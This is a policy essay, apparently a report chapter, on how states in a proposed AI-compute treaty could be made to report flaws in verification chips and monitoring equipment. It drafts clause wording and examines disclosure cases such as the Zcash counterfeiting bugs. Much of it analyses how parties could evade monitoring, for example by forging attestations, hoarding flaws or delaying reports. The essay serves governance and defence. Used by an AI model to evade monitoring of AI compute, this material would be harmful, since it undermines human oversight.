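The most relevant proposal is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an example treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. The treaty's 15 articles would ban large AI training runs and put large groups of AI chips under the supervision of a new international agency. None of them expressly requires a state to report a flaw in a verification method. Much of the technical detail would go into annexes that nobody has fully written, so such a duty could still appear there.

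The closest provision to a duty to report flaws is Article IV, which requires a state that discovers a training run above the limits to report it to the agency and halt it. The article sets no deadline for the report. Because it covers only violations, it would not apply to a method of hiding them that nobody had used yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 version of the same proposal, keeps this duty and makes clear that it applies however the state learned of the run.

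Under Article VII, the agency chooses the verification methods and leads research on better ones, and the parties promise to support that work. B's good-faith argument would start from this promise. The article would also be a convenient place to attach an explicit duty to report. The member states' conference can adopt annexes on the recommendation of the agency's council, but a formal amendment would fail if a single state voted against it.

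Article VIII restricts certain kinds of AI research, and one of its stated purposes is to prevent research that undermines the treaty's own measures. Its list of restricted subjects includes better training methods and faster chips but not weaknesses in verification equipment. The agency can change the list. If it added that subject, Article IX would require each state to set up a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries and to share the reports with the agency, which would come close to a flaw-reporting system. However, Article IX also requires penalties for people who do restricted research, and Article VIII forbids sharing any research that the agency bans outright, so a researcher who deliberately looked for flaws in order to report them might be committing an offence.

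Article X repeats the traditional bans on interfering with national technical means and on deliberate concealment. It also creates an office to receive intelligence from the parties, but does not oblige them to share any. Under Article XI, any state may raise a concern about another's compliance, and the other state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. B could use this to ask A whether it knew of any way to forge attestations. A would then have to confess, refuse to answer or lie, and a lie would be much easier to treat as a breach than silence. But B has to know enough to ask, and A could reply that the question is about equipment and not about its compliance.

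Other provisions could also discourage reports. Article XII permits cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes against a state that is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty. A state that had once used a flaw might fear that reporting it would supply evidence for such an attack. States might also worry about how the agency would respond. Its director-general can change limits on computing or research immediately for 30 days, but cannot change verification methods this way. A new method would need the council's approval, while Article VII already requires AI hardware to be switched off if the agency finds its methods inadequate. A shutdown may therefore be quicker to arrange than a milder remedy. In the November 2025 version, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and each can veto the technical body's decisions, so if one reported a flaw, the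 other could block the response.

### A model clause

The wording below is for the running example and covers only verification components on an agreed list. Each part would encourage a particular kind of evasion.

**Trigger**

> A Party shall report a flaw in listed technology when it can reproduce the flaw, when it has evidence that anyone has used the flaw, or 14 days after it first had reasonable grounds to suspect the flaw, unless it has ruled the flaw out by then, whichever comes first.

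If the duty began only when a state could reproduce a flaw, an agency could tell its engineers not to run the final test, even when they had good reason to think that a chip's key was exposed. If it began only when someone was seen using a flaw, a state could hoard flaws indefinitely without breaching the duty. Suspicion is the earliest trigger, but reporting every odd result at once would send the treaty body too many false leads. The 14 days give engineers time to dismiss most of these, after which a suspicion must be reported even if nobody has investigated it. A state could still avoid writing suspicions down. It could also test a near-identical commercial chip and claim to know nothing about the treaty version, so the list should include products that share the relevant design.

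**Whose knowledge counts**

> A Party is treated as knowing what any of its agencies knows, and what any company, laboratory or person knows through work for that Party on listed technology. No contract or arrangement with a third party excuses a failure to report.

The general law on state responsibility attributes the acts of intelligence agencies and contractors to the state, but it does not settle when one official's knowledge counts as the state's. Without this part of the clause, A could say that its foreign ministry, which handles the treaty, had never heard of the flaw.

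A state would probably evade the duty by keeping the knowledge just outside its government. A could pay a broker for access to B's devices and never ask how the method works. The ban on excuses prevents A from citing a non-disclosure agreement, and the words about work for a Party cover the broker, at least on paper. Flaws that A learns about from allies are harder to cover. According to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, intelligence-sharing arrangements commonly forbid a recipient to pass on information without the permission of the agency that supplied it. A would have to warn its allies in advance that it could not accept flaws in listed technology on those terms. Some allies would then stop sharing them, which A's intelligence service would resent.

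The clause may also affect the two states unequally. China requires vendors to report flaws to the government within 48 hours, so the Chinese state would quickly learn of flaws that another government might not learn of until much later. To reduce this gap, each party could agree to require domestic manufacturers and operators of listed technology to report flaws to it within 24 hours.

**Recipient**

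> The Party shall report to the flaw office of the treaty body. The report counts from the time on the office's receipt.

Requiring a state to report to a single named office prevents it from telling only a chipmaker in its own country and then claiming that it has done its duty. Requiring a receipt prevents it from hiding the news deep in a routine technical return or mentioning it quietly to one of its own nationals on the body's staff. The state might still hint at the flaw in an informal conversation, then produce a note of that conversation if someone else exposes the flaw, but without a receipt the note wouldn't show that it had met its duty.

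**Minimum content**

> The report shall identify the component and version, explain which assurance fails and under what conditions, state whether the Party has reproduced the flaw, and provide any evidence that anyone, including the Party itself, has used it.

A state that wants to comply only on paper will send a vague warning, such as one about "possible weaknesses in key storage". As Johnston found with seals, managers rarely act on warnings like that. The technical report should contain enough detail for the body's engineers to check the flaw for themselves. A state that has exploited the flaw will be tempted to leave out the required account of its own use, and may need some promise of leniency before it provides one.

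**Classified sources**

> A Party may withhold how it learned of a flaw. If the technical details would themselves expose a source, the Party may delay the technical report once, by up to 30 days, but may not delay the alert.

Suppose B learns about a flaw in the taps from a spy inside A's laboratory. Only a few people there know the details, so A might be able to identify the spy even from a report that didn't mention one. Without some protection for its source, B will hide the flaw too. But an intelligence agency can claim that reporting almost any flaw would expose a source, and it could use that claim to delay repeatedly, so the clause permits only one 30-day extension. If B's own engineers found the flaw independently during that time, B would have an innocent explanation for its knowledge. B might still be tempted to claim the extension when no source is in danger, to gain more time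 to use the flaw.

### How fast is fast enough

Existing rules show that a 24-hour notice is realistic, provided that it doesn't have to contain much.

| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A manufacturer, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | It becomes aware that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
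| International Health Regulations | A state, to the World Health Organization (WHO) | It has assessed an event as a possible international health emergency | 24 hours |
| Standard IAEA safeguards agreement | A state, to the IAEA | Nuclear material may be missing, or containment has changed so that removal is possible | Without delay |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A state that receives a request for clarification | Another state's request | 10 days at most |
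| Draft AI treaty, Article XI | A state that receives a concern | Another state's notice | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to clarify |

The reporting rules in the Cyber Resilience Act have applied since 11 September 2026. They bind companies and cover only flaws that someone is already exploiting; reporting other flaws to the authorities is voluntary. If A and B copied this trigger, their treaty would not cover flaws that a state keeps secret as insurance. The Act's 14-day deadline for the final report runs from the day a fix or workaround exists, not from discovery. For a hardware flaw that nobody can fix, that day may never come, so a treaty should count all its deadlines from the event that triggers the duty to report.

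The health regulations are the better model in one respect, because they bind states. But they share a weakness with many reporting deadlines. The 24 hours begin only after a state has assessed the event, so a slow assessment delays the report. Two other provisions partly address this. National authorities are expected to assess urgent events within 48 hours. The WHO can also use information from other sources and ask a state about it, and the state must then give a first reply within 24 hours. Even so, according to the WHO's own timeline, the organisation asked China about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline.

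A clause for A and B could combine these features:

> The Party shall send an alert within 24 hours of the trigger, a technical report within 72 hours and a full assessment within 14 days. It shall then send an update every 14 days until the flaw office closes the case.

The alert needs only the name of the component, the kind of failure and any sign that someone has exploited it. This lets the treaty body send inspectors or take more samples from the taps, while giving a potential cheat little help. The technical report contains enough detail for the body to test the flaw. The full assessment covers how long the flaw has existed and which past attestations it puts in doubt, because those questions take more than a day to answer responsibly.

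Suppose that on day 0 an engineer in B notices that a treaty chip has signed a record that doesn't match its memory. The deadlines would depend on what happened next:

| | Colleague forges an attestation on day 9 | Nobody investigates further | Evidence of use arrives on day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Day 9 | Day 14 | Day 3 |
| Alert | Day 10 | Day 15 | Day 4 |
| Technical report | Day 12 | Day 17 | Day 6 |
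| Full assessment | Day 23 | Day 28 | Day 17 |

B gains five days by ignoring the problem instead of investigating it. That is a small reward for negligence, and B also loses the chance to find out that the suspicion was mistaken. Under the European trigger, B would have to report only in the last case.

The American equities process is too slow for these deadlines, so the United States would have to exempt listed technology from it, or at least send the alert before the board met. An agency that objected to reporting could still delay by disputing whether the trigger had occurred. The clause should therefore let a state send an alert and later withdraw it without penalty, so that unsure officials have less reason to wait.

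### Could the US–China channel carry flaw reports?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, the closest thing so far to a reporting arrangement between the two leading AI powers. LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) reports that before the leaders' summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was proposing that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. After the summit the White House announced the channel and a broader dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI.

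The two governments have agreed to build the channel but have published few details. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. A model clause has to settle these points.

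The White House said the next exchange would take place by November. On 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun and that the two sides would advance it in Shenzhen during President Trump's visit to China. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct line for serious incidents. But on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. By then the November talks had produced stated aims but no published rules, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the direct line or what would happen after an alert.

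In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US broadcaster Voice of America, experts expect the channel to deal with events that have already happened. The technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A flaw in a verification chip that nobody has used would fit neither description. Evidence that someone was using such a flaw to hide a dangerous training run might fit, although the two countries have no AI agreement for the flaw to undermine.

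The channel could still become useful to a later agreement. Triolo thinks both governments would first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents, and then technical staff to handle the notices. A duty to report flaws would need both. A direct line could carry the 24-hour alert, especially if B had found signs that a third party was exploiting a chip both states used.

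The technical report should go elsewhere, because the channel connects two rival governments with no treaty body in between, and B would be handing A a usable weakness. Triolo also says how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information, and few messages would be more sensitive than a flaw report. VOA also quotes Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, who thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. If he is right, the two governments are unlikely to extend the channel to flaw reports soon.

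### Does a duty burden only honest parties?

The strongest objection to a binding duty is that a cheat will ignore it. An honest state will report the flaws it finds, lose any advantage they offered and face awkward questions about how it found them. Its rival will read the reports and keep its own discoveries secret. Similarly, in Moore and colleagues' game, a state whose rival stockpiles flaws loses more by reporting its own than by stockpiling them, if the shared harm of leaving a flaw open is small.

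The objection has some historical support. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but set up no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and went on to build an enormous secret weapons programme. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, so the treaty required little more of it, but the ban clearly did not restrain a government determined to cheat.

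A rough calculation shows how much enforcement a duty would need. In the earlier model of the finder's choice, waiting was worth 0.55 in a quiet year to a state whose flaw was likely to last, on a scale where the largest possible gain from using the flaw was 1. Suppose that reporting is worth 0.3 to that state. A duty adds an expected penalty for silence, *qF*, where *q* is the chance that others discover the silence and *F* is the cost to the state if they do. The state will report if

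0.3 + *qF* > 0.55

so *qF* has to exceed 0.25. If the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, the penalty must be more than five times the largest gain the flaw could bring, which no treaty body is likely to impose on a great power. If the chance is 50 per cent, a penalty of half that gain is enough. A duty that nobody can check would therefore change little for a state that makes only this calculation.

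Few governments decide in that way, however. Under the American equities process, officials who want to keep a flaw secret need only persuade a board. If a treaty required them to report it and domestic law backed that duty, they would have to ask colleagues to break the law with them. Some colleagues would refuse, and the lawyers would want the request in writing. This effect is likely to be strongest in countries with independent courts and a free press, so the duty would constrain some governments more than others, which is a version of the objection.

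The duty also changes what other states can do when they learn that a state hid a flaw. Under present law, if B learned that A had known about a broken chip for three years, B could complain of bad faith but would struggle to identify a breach. With a clear duty, B could demand a remedy, and a sufficiently serious breach could entitle it to suspend its own obligations. The duty would also matter to whistleblowers inside A's government. The draft treaty protects people who report violations, but keeping an unused flaw secret is a violation only if the treaty requires states to report it.

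One-sided reporting also has some value. When either state reports a flaw, the repair stops both from exploiting it, even if the rival had been hoarding it. In Moore and colleagues' game, with a rediscovery rate of one half, a quarter of the discovered flaws stay hidden if only one state reports honestly, compared with all of them if neither does. The honest state bears the burden of reporting, but third countries that rely on the agreement receive much of the benefit and might reasonably share that burden.

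These arguments support a narrow binding duty, limited to listed components and with a first notice that is easy to send. A duty covering every flaw a government knows about would burden honest states far more and give intelligence agencies a strong motive to evade it. Even a narrow duty gives a state less reason to look for flaws, because it must report whatever it finds, and enforcement cannot fix this. The parties could require a minimum amount of testing each year, with engineers from both states working on the same devices. A would then find it hard to search half-heartedly without B's engineers noticing.

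## Disclosure among rivals: proof, secrecy, repair and publication

Once a state reports a flaw, the treaty body's flaw office knows how to use it to cheat or spy, and officials from both states presumably work in the same building. The office has to arrange a repair before anyone exploits the flaw. Software companies have long handled a milder version of this problem through coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can repair a flaw before telling anyone else.

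### From a vendor's inbox to a treaty body

Two international standards cover the vendor's part: ISO/IEC 29147 deals with receiving reports and publishing warnings, and ISO/IEC 30111 with the steps from checking a report to releasing a repair. Neither limits how long a flaw may stay secret, so finders set their own deadlines. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives a vendor 90 days. If the vendor issues a repair in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the repair. The limit drops to seven days if someone is already exploiting the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between finders and vendors, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a repair exists.

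A flaw in a shared component may affect dozens of vendors. CERT/CC's guidance for these cases favours a common publication date, because the first vendor to release a repair exposes everyone else's customers. It also warns that each additional party makes a leak more likely. States A and B could follow the same steps, with changes to each:

| Step | Companies | States A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The vendor acknowledges the report | The flaw office issues a timed receipt and stores the report so that neither state's officials can open it alone |
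| Confirmation | The vendor's engineers reproduce the flaw | Engineers from both states reproduce it on a device from the treaty body's own stock |
| Notice | Other affected vendors hear early, users late | All parties get an alert that names the component and the kind of failure, but only the repair team gets the details |
| Interim protection | The vendor may advise users to switch off a feature | The office suspends the tool or sends more inspectors |
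| Repair | The vendor writes and tests an update | A joint team writes it and both states vet it |
| Publication | The vendor and finder publish together | The office publishes the details and lists the past results that are now in doubt |

Ordinary users hear about a flaw late because they can do little before an update exists. A state benefits from an early alert because it can respond before then, for example by asking for inspections or watching its rival's data centres more closely. Project Zero began a trial of similar alerts in 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, it names the vendor, the product and the deadline, without technical details.

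Confirming the flaw is the most awkward step. If A's engineers help reproduce a flaw that B reported, A learns how to exploit it. If they don't help, A has to take B's word, and B might invent a flaw to shut down A's data centres. Two cryptographic tools could reduce this problem.

### Proving when a state knew

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. To commit to a report *m*, B chooses a long random number *r* and files

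*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one text follows the other. Nobody can work out the report from *c*, and B can't later find a different report that produces the same *c*. When the embargo ends, B releases *r* and *m*, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The random number prevents A from guessing a short report by hashing likely sentences until one matches.

Commitments would be useful when B delays its technical report to protect a spy. B could commit to the report on the day it sends the alert, so it couldn't remove embarrassing evidence during the delay. If A reported the same flaw in the meantime, the commitment would also show that B hadn't copied A's report.

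However, a commitment only shows that B knew about the flaw by a certain date. B might have been using it for three years before that. B could also file a hundred commitments and open only the convenient ones, so the office would have to number them and require B to open every one.

Anthropic already keeps a public ledger of hash commitments for flaws that its AI models have found in other people's software. A company might want such a ledger when it has found many flaws that it is not yet ready to disclose. When Anthropic described the work of its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired, so the company withheld the details.

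### Proving that a flaw exists

A zero-knowledge proof can show that B knows a way to break a program without revealing the method. The most developed example is *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023). *Cheesecloth* aims to help researchers who must choose between publishing a flaw, which endangers users, and telling only the vendor, which may ignore it.

Cheesecloth translates a public program into instructions for a simple imaginary computer with two extra flags. One flag records whether a step has broken the computer's rules, and the other whether the program has done something dangerous, such as writing outside its allotted memory. The prover then shows in zero knowledge that it knows a secret input *w* for which this statement is true:

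> Program *P*, given *w*, runs for at most *T* steps without breaking the computer's rules, and the danger flag ends up set.

The program and the limit *T* are public, but the input that triggers the flaw and the location of the failure in the code stay secret.

Information leaks need a different test. Cuéllar and colleagues label each user's password and set the danger flag if data with one user's label goes out over another user's connection. Ordinary checking tools often warn of leaks that could not occur. A programmer can tolerate these false warnings when checking their own work, but they would be useless as evidence against someone else's program. Cheesecloth accepts only labels that prove a leak, so it doesn't report false leaks, but it misses some real ones.

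Cuéllar and colleagues tried it on three flaws that were already public, using a machine with 128 processor cores:

| Program | Steps needed to show the flaw | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, a graphics converter | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL, with the Heartbleed flaw | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

Two governments could easily provide 37 hours of computing. The preparation is harder, because Cuéllar and colleagues had to divide FFmpeg into parts by hand before their software could simplify it. The proof is also a live exchange between two machines, so B would have to repeat it with every party it wanted to convince.

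For a treaty, the method suits flaws in software that every party can already read, such as the program that compares tap data with declared training runs. It could not directly show that somebody can extract a chip's key with a probe, because no program describes everything a physical chip might do. It also reveals the type of flaw, the length limit and some facts about the instructions involved. Those details are a small hint in a large program like OpenSSL, but they might be all that a rival with a good AI model needs to find the flaw in a treaty device with a few thousand lines of code. The quantum-computing researcher Craig Gidney has pointed out that the proof also identifies who has the secret, so they can be pressured to reveal it.

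Later work covers more kinds of flaw. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes proofs that a hidden series of transactions would drain funds from a blockchain. Such proofs work well because a blockchain's rules are entirely public, which will rarely be true of treaty equipment. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) considers proving to bug hunters that a program contains a deliberately inserted flaw, and warns that doing this for practical software raises many engineering problems.

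In 2026 Google used the technique for its own disclosure. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company's researchers had lowered their estimate of the quantum computer needed to break the cryptography of many blockchains. They kept the attack circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof of the estimate, which they made by running a simulator on the circuits.

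Within weeks, the security company Trail of Bits had forged a better result. Its *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that staff fed the same simulator a private input designed to make it misreport the resources the attack needs. Google corrected the simulator, and its original estimate remained valid. LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* describes two bugs that together allowed false proofs in SP1, the underlying proof software that Google used. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 more flaws in systems of this type, all since fixed.

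State B could therefore exploit a bug in the proof software to "prove" a flaw that doesn't exist. The flaw office could reasonably rely on a proof alone for a few days, for instance to add inspectors, but it should examine the claimed flaw itself before ordering anything as disruptive as a shutdown.

For some treaty flaws, a simple challenge would be more convincing. If B says that the shared proof system is unsound, the office can ask B for a proof that 15 is a prime number that the system accepts as valid. If B says that it can forge attestations, the office can choose a random number and ask B for a statement containing it, with a signature that appears to come from a chip that has never left the office's safe. Success would show that the tool is broken and reveal little about how B broke it.

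### Zcash in 2018: four people and eight months

Users of the cryptocurrency Zcash can hide their payments in a "shielded pool". Each hidden payment carries a zero-knowledge proof that the money isn't counterfeit, so an unsound proof system would let a cheat create counterfeit coins undetected. Zcash's developers have found a flaw of this kind twice. These are the closest real cases to a cheating flaw in a treaty's proof system.

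Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found the earlier flaw on 1 March 2018, the night before he was due to speak at a conference. The Electric Coin Company (2019) explained that the mistake was in a research paper on which Zcash had based its proofs. The paper's procedure for generating public parameters also produced some extra elements. Honest users didn't need them, but a cheat could use them to bypass a check and turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. The software that users ran omitted these elements, but they appeared in a public transcript of the "ceremony" at which several participants had jointly generated the parameters.

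Gabizon told his colleague Sean Bowe, who confirmed the flaw, and they informed the chief executive, Zooko Wilcox, and the chief technology officer, Nathan Wilcox. The company removed the transcript from public view and claimed to have deleted it by accident. Gabizon suggested an emergency upgrade. Bowe proposed hiding the repair in Sapling, an upgrade already planned for later that year, and the others agreed. The four kept the flaw secret even from the company's engineers, and as far as they know, nobody else learned of it before Sapling took effect on 28 October, 241 days after the discovery.

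Other cryptocurrencies had copied the flawed system. On 13 November the company wrote to two of them, Horizen and Komodo. More than two thirds of the affected money was then covered by a repair or a warning. The company told both projects that the flaw was serious and which proof system to adopt instead, but it withheld the cause and didn't say who else had been warned. In December Horizen asked for the details before publication, and the company refused. It had promised both projects to publish within 90 days of writing to them, and it published on 5 February 2019, 84 days later.

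Five days after writing to them, Bowe put the transcript back online. Zcash was safe by then, but Horizen did not finish its repair until January. An attacker who had worked out the flaw independently could therefore have downloaded the transcript needed to exploit it while projects that used the same parameters were still exposed.

Some projects got no warning. Hackett (2019), in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*, reported that Bitcoin Private, with a market value of 18 million dollars, was apparently still vulnerable on the day of publication. It was a rival of Zcash with a disputed past, and Bowe said there had been no way to tell its team responsibly. His judgement may have been right, but when the finder decides who deserves a warning, a rival can be left without one. If a treaty gave A that choice, B would probably not be warned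 either.

The market's reaction is hard to judge. Hackett put the value of all Zcash at about $150 million on the day of the announcement, down from more than $1 billion when Gabizon found the flaw. The fall came before the public knew, during a slump in all cryptocurrencies.

### Zcash in 2026: five days

The later flaw was in Orchard, a newer shielded pool with a different proof system. In April 2026 Shielded Labs, a Swiss non-profit, hired the security researcher Taylor Hornby to look for flaws in Zcash. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) recount in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that Hornby used Claude Opus 4.8 to examine Orchard shortly after Anthropic released the model on 28 May. He found the flaw on 29 May.

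Part of each Orchard proof had to show that *Q* = *kB*, where *k* is a number and *B* is an elliptic curve point taken from earlier in the calculation. According to the formal advisory, OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the code lacked a constraint to make the multiplication use that same *B*. An attacker could substitute another point and still pass the check. (The Windows certificate flaw that the NSA reported in 2020 was a similar oversight.) With the model's help, Hornby wrote a complete attack that produced unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network.

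He reported the flaw late that evening to the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), which maintains the software, and its engineers confirmed it within hours. The Defiant's *Shielded Labs proposes new Zcash upgrade to prove ZEC supply after Orchard* dates the first private talks with miners and exchanges to 31 May. Many more people knew about the flaw before the repair than in 2018, because an emergency change to a cryptocurrency works only if most of the network adopts it together.

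Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability* (2026) explains that the developers made the repair in two stages, switching Orchard off first, because a direct repair would have revealed too much about the flaw to attackers. The notice for one version of the emergency software, Zcash Foundation's *Zebra 4.5.2*, mentioned only "a security issue". An attempt to activate the shutdown on 1 June failed, but a second version worked early on 2 June. Wilcox and colleagues count the response as complete on that day. The corrected proof system started on 3 June, after Orchard had been off for roughly 24 hours.

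The public account by Wilcox and colleagues was online by 8 June. The price of Zcash's coin, ZEC, fell by more than half after the disclosure, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability*. The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade* reports that it later recovered some of the loss. A rise of 42 per cent after a fall of 50 per cent would leave the price about 30 per cent below where it began. The reaction was severe even though the developers had closed the flaw and nobody had shown that anyone had used it. A government could conclude that disclosure is damaging, although a leak during a long silence might well have done more damage.

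Keeping a flaw secret for eight months was risky in 2018 and would have been much riskier in 2026. The 2018 attack needed a transcript that the company could take offline. But anybody could read the code containing the Orchard flaw, and other people would soon have AI tools as good as Hornby's.

### What nobody could prove about the past

In both cases the developers thought earlier counterfeiting was unlikely because experts had missed the flaws for years. In 2018 the company also searched the transaction record for traces an attack might have left and found none. Neither argument proves that no counterfeiting took place. According to *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (Schneier, 2026), the bad news was that nobody could know whether someone had stolen money through Orchard.

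A zero-knowledge proof reveals so little that a valid proof of a false statement looks exactly like an honest one, so studying past proofs cannot show whether the statements were true. The same would apply to a treaty proof that State A had trained a model within the rules.

Zcash has a partial remedy called a turnstile, which never lets more money leave a pool than went in. Suppose honest users have put 4.5 million coins into Orchard and a cheat has secretly added one million. Only 4.5 million can leave. The total supply is safe, but the last million coins left in the pool are worthless, and they may belong to honest users, since a cheat would try to leave early. A reader who replied to Wilcox and colleagues raised this concern. Turnstiles can also have flaws. *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated* (2026) compares them to blast doors but lists a turnstile accounting bug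 among the flaws that a researcher reported on 4 April.

In late July the developers opened a replacement pool, Ironwood, and restricted Orchard to withdrawals through the turnstile. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One* quotes Wilcox on what this allows. Anyone can now check that the supply in use is correct, because any excess coins are trapped in the old pool. Many users had missed that this doesn't show that nobody ever made counterfeits.

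A treaty could aim for something similar. After a repair, A and B could each use the corrected system to prove again that their current models came from permitted training. To do so, they would have to keep the data and records of every declared run under seal. A state that had cheated might say it had lost its records, as the Zcash company did with its transcript, so the treaty should treat missing records as a failure to comply. A separate limit on the total computing that a data centre's power supply allows would act as a turnstile, since it doesn't depend on the proofs.

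### Leaks from early-warning lists

Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives selected security companies advance details of flaws so that they can protect customers as soon as a repair comes out. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement after attack code for a Windows flaw had leaked. A more serious suspicion from 2025 has not been confirmed.

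In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Dustin Childs, whose organisation ran the contest, told Reuters that members of the programme received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 7 July, the day before it released its repair. Attackers got round the incomplete repair and had broken into hundreds of organisations by late July. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China.

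The dates led Childs and others to suspect a leak, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether one had come from the programme. Nobody has publicly proved that there was a leak. Someone could have learned about the attack through the contest or found the same flaws independently. Microsoft nevertheless changed its rules in August so that members in China and other countries that require companies to report flaws to the government would no longer receive sample attack code in advance.

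Repairs can also break an embargo. In 2017 researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of flaws that affected most modern processors. The companies planned to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018, but had to do so six days early because outsiders noticed unusual changes to the public code of Linux, an operating system, and guessed the reason. Intel had reportedly warned some large customers, including Chinese companies, before it told the US government.

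A flaw office could make leaks easier to trace by giving each recipient a slightly different text. It can't prevent leaks altogether, and the risk depends on the number of insiders multiplied by the time they must keep the secret. Suppose each insider has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in any month. If four people must keep a secret for eight months, as in 2018, the chance of a leak is 28 per cent. For 40 people, it is about 6 per cent over five days and more than 99 per cent over 18 months.

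### A repair that takes five days or 18 months

Suppose B reports that a treaty chip has a flaw that allows cheating. If the flaw is in the chip's software, a joint team can repair it in five days. If it is in the hardware, replacing the chips takes 18 months. Giving every party the details lets each of them cheat until the repair is finished. If only the repair team is told, the other parties keep relying on a flawed chip, and a rival that already knows the flaw can use it undisturbed. Alerting every party without giving details is an intermediate option.

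Three numbers decide which is best. Let *a* be the average chance, over the repair period, that a rival has the flaw when nobody has warned the parties. Let *b* be the same chance after an alert, which tells the rival where to look. Let *k* be the share of the harm that still gets past inspectors and other checks once the parties know they should be suspicious. The daily harm is then proportional to

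- *a*, if only the repair team knows
- *bk*, if all parties get an alert
- *k*, if all parties get the details.

An alert is never worse than full details, because *b* cannot exceed 1. It is better than silence when *bk* is smaller than *a*. In a five-day repair, there is little time to find the flaw or to move inspectors, so take *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.8. Over 18 months, rivals have far more time to search and inspectors far more time to prepare, so take *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.2. Multiplying by the length of the repair gives the harm, measured in days of unhindered cheating:

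| Who hears what | Software, 5 days | Hardware, 540 days |
|---|---|---|
| All parties get the details | 4.0 | 108 |
| Only the repair team knows | 0.5 | 270 |
| All parties get an alert | 0.8 | 97 |
| Alert, with large training runs paused | 0.1 | Too costly |

The last row assumes that a pause cuts *k* to 0.1. These inputs are invented, and the least certain is *a* for the hardware flaw. If *a* were below 0.18, silence would be better than an alert even over 18 months. It is probably higher, although rediscovery rates from ordinary software might suggest otherwise, because a rival's experts are looking for exactly this kind of flaw and a leak over such a long period is nearly certain.

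For the software flaw, pausing is the best choice if the parties can tolerate five idle days, and it is essentially what Zcash did with Orchard. A would infer from the pause that something was wrong. The treaty body could make this inference less certain by ordering a few unannounced pauses every year as drills. That would be much safer than a cover story like the one in 2018, because a rival that caught the treaty body lying would have reason to doubt everything else it said. The repair team could also stay in isolation until the work was finished, as the people who write China's university entrance exam do, since isolation is bearable for five days, though not for 18 months.

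The parties should get an alert about the hardware flaw at once, along with a plan to rely less on the chip. Inspectors would replace chips first in the data centres best able to train advanced models, while the taps kept larger samples elsewhere. The details of the flaw will probably leak long before the last chip is replaced, so the office should plan its checks as if everyone knows the details.

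A flaw that allows spying should be disclosed faster, because the possible victim can protect itself. If a network tap leaks A's secrets, A should be able to disconnect it within hours and accept inspectors in its place. Once the tap is disconnected, warning all parties carries little risk, because no one can use it to steal secrets.

### Checking that a repair is not a planted flaw

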